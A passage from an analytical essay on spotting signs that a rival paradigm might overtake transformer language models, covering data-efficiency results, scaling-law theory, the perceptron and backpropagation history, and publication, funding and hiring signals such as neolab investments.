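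Later, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for this gain by saving many snapshots from one or two long training runs instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. It raised the learning rate at the start of each short cycle to push the model towards a different solution, then lowered it before taking the next snapshot. It weighted the snapshots using a small set of text that none of the models had trained on. With about 56 passes, the method matched an ensemble that had used 256. That is 4.6 times fewer passes, but the saving in compute is probably closer to 2.5-fold, because q0 loops its layers from the start and runs the previous snapshot as a teacher. With 960 passes, the multiplier reached 12.9.

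These multipliers are high partly because the baseline is weak. The reference curve comes from standard models with a loss of 4.73 after training on 100 million tokens. Q Labs' own design reached 3.80 after a single pass and 3.365 after four, without any ensemble. By the contest's formula, those four ordinary passes already count as a fourfold gain in data efficiency, so the ensembles and hundreds of extra passes added a gain closer to threefold. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, measuring a new regularisation method against a baseline that already has strong regularisation.

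Mandal and colleagues also report a multiplier of 16 on three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. But the reference models improve so slowly on these tests that an error of one percentage point in the average score would move the multiplier to about 13 or 19.

Contests with so little text can also make a good design look bad. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) describes a modified transformer that saved compute in a single pass over the data only when it had more than about 75 different tokens per parameter. With 400 tokens per parameter and two passes, a small version needed little more than half the standard transformer's compute. Q Labs' models have only about 0.06 tokens per parameter, so this design would probably seem to waste compute there.

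Mandal and colleagues describe their work as a shift from training one model to exploring a population of them. But each member is still a transformer that learns by predicting text, so the method strengthens the leading paradigm. The results suggest that when text runs out, this paradigm could keep improving for some time by using more compute. That weakens a common argument for a new paradigm, which is that the leading one will stall without more text.

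### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Recursive reasoning models look more like a different kind of learner. They pass a problem through a small network repeatedly, refining an internal draft of the answer instead of writing out their reasoning in words as a language model would. The startup Sapient Intelligence released the best-known one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), in June 2025. Its two modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly, imitate the different timescales at which parts of the brain work. According to IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?*, HRM outperformed leading language models of the time on several reasoning benchmarks despite being many times smaller.

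HRM's most noted result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM had 27 million parameters and was trained on roughly a thousand puzzles and no general text. It scored about 40%, beating several commercial language models but not the strongest. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% the previous December, at far greater cost.

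The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on its private puzzles and measured a score of 32%. It then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The two-speed hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little. An ordinary transformer of about the same size came within roughly five percentage points without special tuning. Repeated refinement mattered much more, and so did training on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped.

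The foundation also found that HRM was hardly learning a general skill. Its training set included the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, and it recognised each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without being retrained. When the foundation trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. Most of its ability therefore came from practising on the test puzzles' own examples. The rules allow this, but the language models in the comparison had no such practice.

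In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A smaller system without the hierarchy did better than the original, which supports the foundation's diagnosis. It also shows that the advantage over language models did not depend on one team's code, although each trained copy solves only one family of puzzles.

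Newer small models compete on cost. Pathway (2026) announced that its 150-million-parameter model had set a new standard for ARC-AGI-1 performance at a given price. The company calculated its cost from hardware time, while its rivals' costs may reflect what providers charge customers, so the difference in efficiency could be smaller than it appears.

### HRM-Text and its unusual training data

Sapient then tried to apply the idea to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500. It trained on 40 billion different tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. For each token, the model runs its fast module three times and its slow module once, then repeats the whole cycle. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.7% on MMLU, which covers knowledge of 57 subjects. These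 scores are in the range of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had trained on roughly 100 to 900 times as many tokens.

HRM-Text trained only on instructions paired with responses, whereas most language models begin with raw web pages. Chen and colleagues object that this difference makes it hard to tell how much the repeated layers contributed to the gain. If the architecture were responsible for a gain that large, it would be among the best evidence yet for a challenger.

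Wang and colleagues largely isolated the effect of their changes by training an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, kind of data and amount of compute as their own model, then introducing the changes one at a time.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting every token | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, predicting only the responses | 47.7% | 69.8% |
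| The same, reading each instruction in both directions | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

On GSM8K, the two changes to the training method added about 27 points and the new architecture about 9. The ordinary transformer scored 75.1%, already close to the 77.7% of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which trained on 9 trillion tokens. On MMLU, the architecture added about 7.5 points, but only about 4 over a 3-billion-parameter transformer that used the same data and about the same compute. So Wang and colleagues have good evidence that recursion helps, but an ordinary transformer could have achieved most of the hundredfold saving in data.

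Part of that saving also comes from how the training data is counted. The largest source of training text, FLAN, consists of existing language benchmarks rewritten as instructions. It includes training questions from several benchmarks that the team later used to test the model. The team checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text and found a significant effect on only one benchmark, where the model still scored 81% on the questions that had not leaked. That rules out most simple copying, but the model still had the advantage of practicing on questions of the same type. Other sources contain answers written by much larger language models. For example, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions in OpenMathInstruct-2, and HRM-Text's count does not include the trillions of tokens used to train that model.

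The scores are uneven, as this explanation would predict. HRM-Text did best on mathematics and on question formats it had been trained on. It trailed several of the larger-data models on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Wang and colleagues agree that broad factual knowledge depends more on model size and the breadth of the training data, and suggest pairing a small reasoning model with an external store of facts.

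It is also unclear how recursion behaves in larger models. HRM-Text's published results stop at 1 billion parameters. At that size, a version based on TRM was unstable in training when the team matched its compute by cutting the number of repetitions.

### Three earlier data-efficient systems

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian Program Learning, a system that could learn a new handwritten character from one example. It represented each character as a small drawing program that specified the pen strokes, their parts and how the parts joined. Given one image, it searched for the programs most likely to have produced it, then used them to pick out the same character from 20 new images. It made errors on 3.3% of trials, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network in the study.

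The system needed only one example because it started with a lot of information about handwriting. Its designers had built in the idea that characters are made of strokes, and it had learned how people typically draw them from recordings of pen movements in 30 alphabets. Nobody has an equally compact theory of how people produce photographs or arguments, so there was no obvious way to extend the method to them. The researchers' test set, Omniglot, influenced the field more than the system did. It became a standard benchmark for neural networks that learn from few examples, and these networks soon did very well on easier versions of the task.

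Two years later the startup Vicarious reported a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites displayed to keep out automated programs. It solved about two-thirds of Google's after training on a handful of clean examples of each character. A conventional neural network was more accurate but had needed about 2.3 million labelled images. Vicarious's designers had built in the assumption that an object consists of an outline and a separate surface, which let the system separate overlapping letters. This works well for printed characters but much less well for natural scenes. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. Conventional neural networks continued to dominate computer vision.

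EfficientZero, from 2021, is stronger evidence because its designers gave it no knowledge of particular tasks. It learned each of 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play and exceeded the human reference score on the median game. An earlier DeepMind system needed roughly 500 times as much play for similar results. EfficientZero learned a model of how each game responds to the controls, then planned by simulating sequences of moves with that model. A successor in 2024 extended the approach to simulated robots.

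The approach stayed narrow for other reasons. Each game needed a new network trained from scratch, so skill at one game didn't help with the next. It also relied on frequent, unambiguous scores and a simulator that could restart after every failure, and most useful work offers neither. It has remained data-efficient in its own field for years without producing a general system.

Meanwhile, the leading paradigm became data-efficient in a different sense. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. That ability depended on earlier training on hundreds of billions of tokens. *Bayesian Program Learning* similarly depended on its 30 alphabets, and a person playing an Atari game for the first time has known for years what ladders and keys are for. A claim that a system learned something "from one example" therefore needs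 to account for everything the system had already learned or received from its designers.

### A result that would be hard to explain away

The strongest sign would be a data multiplier that grows with the amount of text. By the same algebra as for compute, a challenger whose loss falls with exponent β₂, against the incumbent's β₁, has a data multiplier proportional to

D^(β₂/β₁ − 1)

where D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a challenger has a multiplier of 10 at 100 million tokens. If the exponents are equal, it still has a multiplier of 10 at 10 trillion. If its exponent is 20% larger, the multiplier reaches 100. Three or four dataset sizes, each ten times the last, should be enough to distinguish these cases, provided that the researchers tune both methods at every size.

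The baseline would have to include several passes over the text, strong weight decay and an ensemble given the same compute as the new system, since those methods alone improve sample efficiency by a factor of three or more. Both systems would need to train on the same raw text, which could not include anything written by a larger model or practice questions modelled on the tests. The tests would have to cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and unfamiliar tasks, and the same trained system would have to attempt all of them.

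No result so far comes close to meeting all these conditions. Q Labs has published multipliers only for 100 million tokens and calls the behaviour at larger scale an open question. HRM-Text and EfficientZero each have one main dataset size. Kim and colleagues measured their multiplier at several sizes and predict from fitted curves that it will stay constant.

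## Theoretical advances as signs

A theory could give earlier notice than any experiment, because nobody has to build a large system first. If researchers knew why the leading paradigm's error falls so slowly, they could work out which changes would make it fall faster, and observers could watch for a new paradigm that makes those changes.

### Why error might fall as the sixth root of compute

Liu and Gore, at MIT, trace the exponents of today's language models to three mechanisms, which involve training time, width and depth.

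The first comes from how a model makes predictions. It gives every possible next token a score, y, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + … + e^(y_n))

In most text a few continuations are far likelier than the rest, so the model has to push its scores far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, calculated how fast this happens in a network with one layer. Let β be the typical spread of the scores. While β is large but still well short of its target, the loss is roughly c/β, where c is a constant. The gradient that drives further learning is roughly c/β², so it weakens faster than the loss does. β therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², which makes β³ proportional to training time, and

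loss ∝ 1/β ∝ (training time)^(−1/3)

Halving this part of the error takes eight times as much training. The derivation depends on peaked probabilities and almost nothing else about the text. When the network learned flat probabilities instead, the loss fell much faster, almost exponentially.

The second mechanism concerns a model's width, m. The model represents concepts as directions in a space with m dimensions. It represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. As a result, the directions overlap and the concepts interfere. The average squared overlap of random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

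The third concerns the number of layers, ℓ. Trained transformer layers seem to make small, similar corrections instead of building on one another in a hierarchy. Averaging many independent corrections leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ.

Large models mostly see each token once, so training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D. Adding the three parts to the irreducible loss L₀ gives

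L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

To halve the reducible error, developers need eight times as many training tokens, twice the width and twice the depth. The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth (m²·ℓ), so it also rises eightfold. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 64-fold. Reducible error is therefore inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute.

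Liu and Gore checked the formula against three families of published models. For Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the time exponent was between 0.31 and 0.37 when they let it vary. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a measured width exponent of 0.91 in open language models, close to the predicted 1, but warns that this match does not show what drives the loss throughout the network.

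The exponent of one-sixth, or 0.167, is larger than several published compute exponents of about 0.05 collected in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Most of the difference comes from the irreducible error. If researchers fit a power law to the whole loss without subtracting this error, the exponent they get is the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With a reducible share of 30%, an exponent of 0.167 would appear as 0.05. Comparing two exponents therefore requires checking what each team subtracted from the loss.

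### What a challenger would have to change

If Liu and Gore are right, a challenger can have a steeper curve only if it avoids at least one of the three mechanisms. The same arithmetic gives the gain from avoiding each one. The 1/ℓ³ law in the table comes from their theory and would apply if layers carried out successive steps of one smooth transformation. The other alternatives are invented for comparison.

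| Law that changes | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Compute exponent | Growth in multiplier per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 times | 0.167 | none |
| Depth: 1/ℓ³ instead of 1/ℓ | about 40 times | 0.188 | 33% |
| Width: 1/m² instead of 1/m | 32 times | 0.200 | 58% |
| Training time: power of 1/2 instead of 1/3 | 32 times | 0.200 | 58% |
| Training time: power of 1 instead of 1/3 | 16 times | 0.250 | 216% |

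Training time offers the most room for improvement, so a system that learns without pushing softmax scores apart would deserve particular attention. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts, looped layers and attention residuals to change only the coefficients if the mechanisms stay the same. They also treat Muon as a constant speed-up.

The measured exponents fit this list only partly. Chen and colleagues raised theirs by about 5% with a growing transformer. They intended their changes to make deep layers contribute more, which may have weakened the depth mechanism. That would be consistent with the theory. Mixture-of-experts is harder to explain, because Krajewski and colleagues estimated that its multiplier doubles between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest shift on record, from the LSTM to the transformer, left the softmax output in place. The list is therefore probably incomplete, at least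 for models as small as those tested. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. This condition is reasonable but makes the theory hard to refute with experiments a university can afford.

Most earlier theories attribute the exponents to the data instead. Text contains some common patterns and many rarer ones. If a model learns the common ones first, its error falls at a rate that depends on how quickly the remaining patterns get rarer. One such theory uses the statistics of language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore reply that this matches early training, before the probabilities become peaked, and that the exponent later rises to about a third. The dispute matters to an observer because, if the data determines the exponent, a challenger might get a steeper curve by learning from something other than text.

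Both accounts leave room for architecture to matter in some fields. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes networks that predict the forces between atoms. When researchers built in the rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it, the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute changed. That rule is exact in physics, but nobody has found an equally simple one for language.

Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis. They expect near-term gains to come from better coefficients, and they hope that studying the coefficients will also show how to improve the exponents.

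### A larger exponent from the optimizer

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a much larger shift, though only in a simplified model. The model, random-feature regression, is a network of N units whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs, so theorists can analyse the model almost completely. The inputs vary greatly in a few directions and progressively less in the others, roughly as representations of language do.

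Plain gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the rest slowly, an imbalance that optimizers such as Muon reduce. With language-like data, the exponents relating error to model size were:

| Optimizer | Exponent, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 ± 0.066 |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.163 ± 0.069 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.308 ± 0.026 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.314 ± 0.023 |

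Doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 8% at the smallest exponent and 20% at the largest. The gap nearly closed when the inputs varied more evenly across directions, as the explanation implies it should.

The experiment is a poor guide to language models for several reasons. Developers don't train language models with plain gradient descent, so the relevant comparison is between AdamW and Muon, where the gap is smaller. The exponents describe model size and don't account for the compute each update takes. The natural-gradient method also solved for the best weights directly, while gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps. Part of the gap probably reflects unfinished training, because gradient descent should approach much the same answer in a problem this simple if it runs long enough. Ramani and Jain, however, say that the effect is more than faster convergence.

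Unlike this model, real networks also learn their own features. In language models, Muon's speed-up stayed near 1.4 in the best-tuned comparisons, which implies an unchanged exponent. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) widened the inner layers of a small transformer and measured how many directions those layers used substantially. For rare tokens, that number grew as width to the power of 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. So Muon seems to spread learning more evenly in real transformers, but nobody has shown that this steepens the loss curve.

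Ramani and Jain propose a direct test: training models the size of GPT-2 with both optimizers, on ordinary text and on a version altered to even out the variation. If the theory holds for these models, Muon's advantage should shrink on the altered version. The test was beyond their budget.

### The limits that Minsky and Papert proved

Theory can also turn people away from an approach that works. Rosenblatt's perceptron had one layer of adjustable connections, and its learning rule was guaranteed to find correct weights if they existed. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) showed that no such weights exist for some simple tasks.

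The smallest example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output unit turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each input x is 0 or 1. Each input alone must turn the unit on, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. When both inputs are 0 the unit must stay off, so θ ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are 1, where it should be off, and no choice of weights and threshold can prevent this.

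The book's theorems were more general, covering perceptrons in which a fixed first stage of units processes small parts of an image and a single output unit weighs the results. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one first-stage unit receives input from the entire image. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, it needs a unit that receives input from more points as the image grows.

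These theorems are correct, but an extra layer removes the first obstacle. A hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on can suppress the output in that case. Researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement", not a theorem, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

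Many readers missed the distinction. In a 1988 essay (on the site Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*), Papert wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural-network approach to modelling the mind was dead. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on hand-written rules. The dates partly support him. A leading group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of funding for neural networks in 1966, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already moved to signal processing. However, Minsky had been making similar criticisms in public for years before the book came out, so the effect of the mathematics is hard to separate from that of the competition for money.

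Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that perceptron researchers had always seen the single layer as a first step. Observers today should likewise check whether an impossibility proof's assumptions describe the system that the challenger's developers intend to build.

### How long backpropagation waited

The missing training method was backpropagation. The program runs the network forward, measures the error of each output unit, and then works backward to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed. For hidden unit j, the error signal is

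δ_j = f′(a_j) × (w_1j·δ_1 + w_2j·δ_2 + …)

Here a_j is the unit's total input, the δ's in the brackets are the errors of the units it feeds, and the w's are the strengths of those connections. The factor f′ is the slope of the unit's activation function. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so their slope was zero everywhere except at the jump. No useful signal could pass back through them, a problem that a smooth activation function solved.

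Control engineers were using calculations similar to backpropagation by the 1960s. Paul Werbos proposed such a method for neural networks in the early 1970s, as a Harvard doctoral student. By his account, Minsky told him that it was not promising, and his thesis committee wanted a different application. His 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting. Minsky later recalled that he had thought the idea impractical because it learned slowly and could get stuck on poor solutions. Two other researchers independently developed similar methods in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that made backpropagation popular.

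It took another 26 years, until 2012, for a network trained this way to win the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convince most of the field. Someone who saw the importance of Werbos's thesis when it appeared would have been right, but would have had to wait 38 years for that win.

The two delays probably had different causes. Papert said that the 1986 experiments were small enough to run on computers of the 1960s, which suggests that the first delay was due more to lack of interest than to hardware. That remains disputed. In the comments on the online essay *the perceptron controversy*, one reader estimates that magnetic-core hardware of the 1960s could have trained a backgammon network from the 1990s in about a day, while a computer engineer argues that neural hardware would have been too expensive. The second delay ended when researchers had more than a million labelled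 images and graphics chips fast enough to train networks on them. An observer could not have predicted from theorems about backpropagation when the images and chips would become available.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

Backpropagation's delay was unusually long, but long delays were common. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known advances.

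| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object classification | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
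| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages match his figures of about 18 years and less than three years. He suggests that datasets were the bottleneck and that algorithms capable of further breakthroughs may already have been published.

His choice of cases weakens that conclusion. All six are successes, so they don't show how many old algorithms or new datasets produced no advance. Developers also tend to use the newest data they can get, which makes the dataset look recent whatever the bottleneck was. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the advance, so it provided no early warning. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of games to play. Deep Blue relied heavily on custom chess chips, which the comparison leaves out.

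The delay in each case also depends on which algorithm counts as the main one. Wissner-Gross dates the Atari player from Q-learning, a method for learning the value of actions, but DeepMind's contribution, combining it with a deep network, was much newer. Recent delays have also been shorter. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer was published, and popular image generators came about seven years after the theory of diffusion models. The 18-year average is therefore of little use for predicting how long a theory published in 2026 would take to produce a breakthrough.

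These delays limit what an observer can learn from a theoretical advance. The advance can justify an experiment that would otherwise look arbitrary, such as measuring how error falls with training time in a system that has no softmax. A clear result at several scales would be much stronger evidence than the theory alone. Even then, practical success could be a few years or several decades away, depending on data, chips and funding.

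## What publications, hiring, funding and computing purchases reveal

A new paradigm needs people, money and chips as well as a good idea. Outsiders who cannot judge the research can often still track the people, money and chips through conference proceedings, company registers, LinkedIn profiles and press releases. But people and money also flow to ideas just because they are fashionable, so these signs often appear for paradigms that do not go on to overtake the leading one.

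### Counting conference papers

Khanbayov and Kurban built their signature for surging topics from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract keywords and counted the papers on each topic every year. The signature flags a topic that meets four criteria:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
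- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

The researchers set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. They then checked which topics had at least tripled their 2022 paper count in any year up to 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
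| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The false alarms were mostly topics that were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off, such as offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded attempts. The misses included interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. It grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the recency criterion. That criterion would also exclude an old idea that comes back, as neural networks did. Reinforcement learning, on which Silver is betting, could never trigger the signature, because it was a large, steadily growing topic throughout the period.

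Tripling a topic's paper count is an easier target than it sounds. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown about 2.3-fold. A topic that tripled over that period would have increased its share by only about a third.

The test was not completely blind either. Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using earlier data, but they already knew about later events when they chose their criteria. They had studied five past surges, including that of large language models, which they date to after 2022.

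### What a flag adds to a forecast

To use a flag in a forecast, an observer needs to know how much more often it appears before a surge than otherwise. The signature flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled and 52 of the 193 that did not. The ratio of those two rates is the *likelihood ratio*:

(19/30) / (52/193) = 0.633 / 0.269 ≈ 2.35

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, 2.35. Suppose an observer gives a challenger a 1% chance of overtaking, or odds of 1 to 99, and assumes the flag is as informative about overtaking as it is about surges. A flag raises the odds to 2.35 to 99, which is a probability of 2.35/(2.35 + 99), or about 2.3%. Without a flag, the probability falls to about 0.5%. Because the data include only 30 surges, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.4.

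Even 2.3% is too high, because a topic can triple without overtaking anything. If the signature appeared as often in future winners as in other surging topics, the ratio would be closer to 2, because winners would be compared with all other topics, including those that surge and still lose.

Most of the topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight for 2026 to 2028 extend the leading paradigm. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 to 216 in a year, and papers on software agents and on letting models look up documents also multiplied. The clearest challengers on the list are state-space models, which went from 11 papers to 42, and world models, which went from 10 to 40. Khanbayov and Kurban expect papers on state-space models to surge by 2027 if the models prove competitive on images and long texts. But since Mamba, a state-space model, is now used mainly in hybrids, more papers might only mean that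 developers of the leading paradigm were adopting the idea.

Paper counts can also rise too late to serve as a warning. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of these researchers were following a success that was already well known.

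### When researchers stop publishing

Missing papers are sometimes more informative than a surge of papers. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously and wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found almost nothing new on nuclear fission, and the leading American and British specialists had stopped writing about it. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy, but Stalin did not have to rely on his letter alone, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

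Flyorov's inference worked because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, and many people who normally published everything stopped publishing on it at about the same time. Competition gives AI companies a much more ordinary reason for silence. In 2020 OpenAI published the size and design of GPT-3. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers argue harder for permission to publish. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

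If companies withhold important and routine results alike, silence is about equally common with and without a breakthrough, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is weak evidence of either. For example, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design. Later reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, said it was a mixture-of-experts transformer. If they are right, it was a mistake to take the secrecy as evidence of a new paradigm.

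A drop in publishing on one challenger would be more informative than a general decline. An observer could list the researchers who regularly publish on that challenger and compare how often they publish on it and on other subjects, which would remove the effect of a general clampdown. Totals like Khanbayov and Kurban's would not reveal such a change, because a few dozen missing papers would barely alter a count of nearly 20,000.

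The secrecy is also incomplete. DeepSeek and Moonshot still describe their architectures in detail, and information sometimes leaks, as it did before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. But much of the field's progress has come from companies that are now publishing less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that 29 of 36 innovations behind two leading open models came from industry, including seven from Google or DeepMind, among them the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

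### Money before results

Investors have put large sums into laboratories that had shown few or no results. In its essay *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the venture capital firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new research-led AI companies that together raised $40 billion in three years. People in the industry call them *neolabs*. Some build language models, while others are pursuing a rival approach.

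Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the most extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, which press reports put at about $5 billion. As of 25 November 2026, SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

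Other founders have at least described their approach. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round, as Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). LeCun's AMI Labs raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue, according to the news outlet Transformer. In January 2026, Flapping Airplanes, which works on sample efficiency, announced $180 million in funding.

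FutureSearch has estimated when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, for a company that releases nothing, if credible reporting and independent experts place it in that class.

| Laboratory | Money raised | Stated bet | Median forecast for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | Safe superintelligence, by undisclosed methods | April 2031 |
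| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Trial and error, without human data | October 2036 |
| AMI Labs | over $1 billion | World models | June 2039 |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Sample efficiency | not included |

These dates are very uncertain. The range for AMI Labs runs from September 2030 to never, and FutureSearch's median for SSI varies from early 2029 to April 2031 depending on the analysis. Reaching the top five would also only mean that a model had caught up with the leaders. Still, forecasters who took the funding into account did not conclude that any of these companies was close to taking the lead.

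Investors can fund a new paradigm without believing it will probably overtake the leading one. Suppose the company that built the leading AI system would be worth $1 trillion. Ignoring later share issues, someone who invests in a company at a $5 billion valuation breaks even on average if it has a 0.5% chance of becoming that leader, and gets ten times their money back on average if the chance is 5%. Even these figures may be too high, because investors can also profit from a buyout. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2025, when SSI had released nothing.

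Large funding rounds are also less informative when many companies raise them. If one of the 40 neolabs eventually overtakes the incumbent, only 2.5% of the companies flagged by large funding will have been winners. Funding could also miss the winner, as it would have missed the transformer, which Google employees developed without having to raise a round.

Funding may reflect unpublished results that investors have seen. But Sutskever, Silver and LeCun were famous before they founded their companies, and their reputations alone could explain much of the investment. Reputation would be a weaker explanation for a large investment in unknown researchers after a private demonstration. Funding has one advantage over paper counts as a predictor, because it also makes an approach more likely to succeed. An approach that needs a $200 million experiment will fail if nobody funds the experiment.

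### The SSI launch that did not happen

In August 2026, SSI provided a good test of how to treat rumours. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said SSI was about to launch its first model. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, put the launch within days. It also quoted unnamed experts who believed the model could update its own parameters while reading a document. That would be a form of continual learning, one of the milestones on Cremer and Whittlestone's map.

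No launch followed, and nobody has confirmed the technical claims. In August, FutureSearch gave SSI a 38% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026. By 25 November it had cut that to 3%. It now considers complete silence through the end of 2028 the most likely single outcome, at 40%.

There were good reasons for doubt at the time. In a separate analysis, FutureSearch called the rumour very weak evidence that SSI would soon reach the frontier, because it was second-hand, had no independent support and contradicted SSI's stated plan to release no products before superintelligence. Baker also had a financial interest in SSI's success. A first model from SSI would probably not have led the field either. Inkling, for example, the first model from Thinking Machines, a neolab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, scored roughly 20 points below the best models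 on a leading index.

### Researchers who change jobs

Hiring is usually easier to see than research. Ineffable's six new "cofounders" updated their LinkedIn profiles before the company confirmed their appointments in September 2026. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, the 2019 system that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. The team clearly knows how to run reinforcement learning at scale, but that is weak evidence that the method can produce general intelligence.

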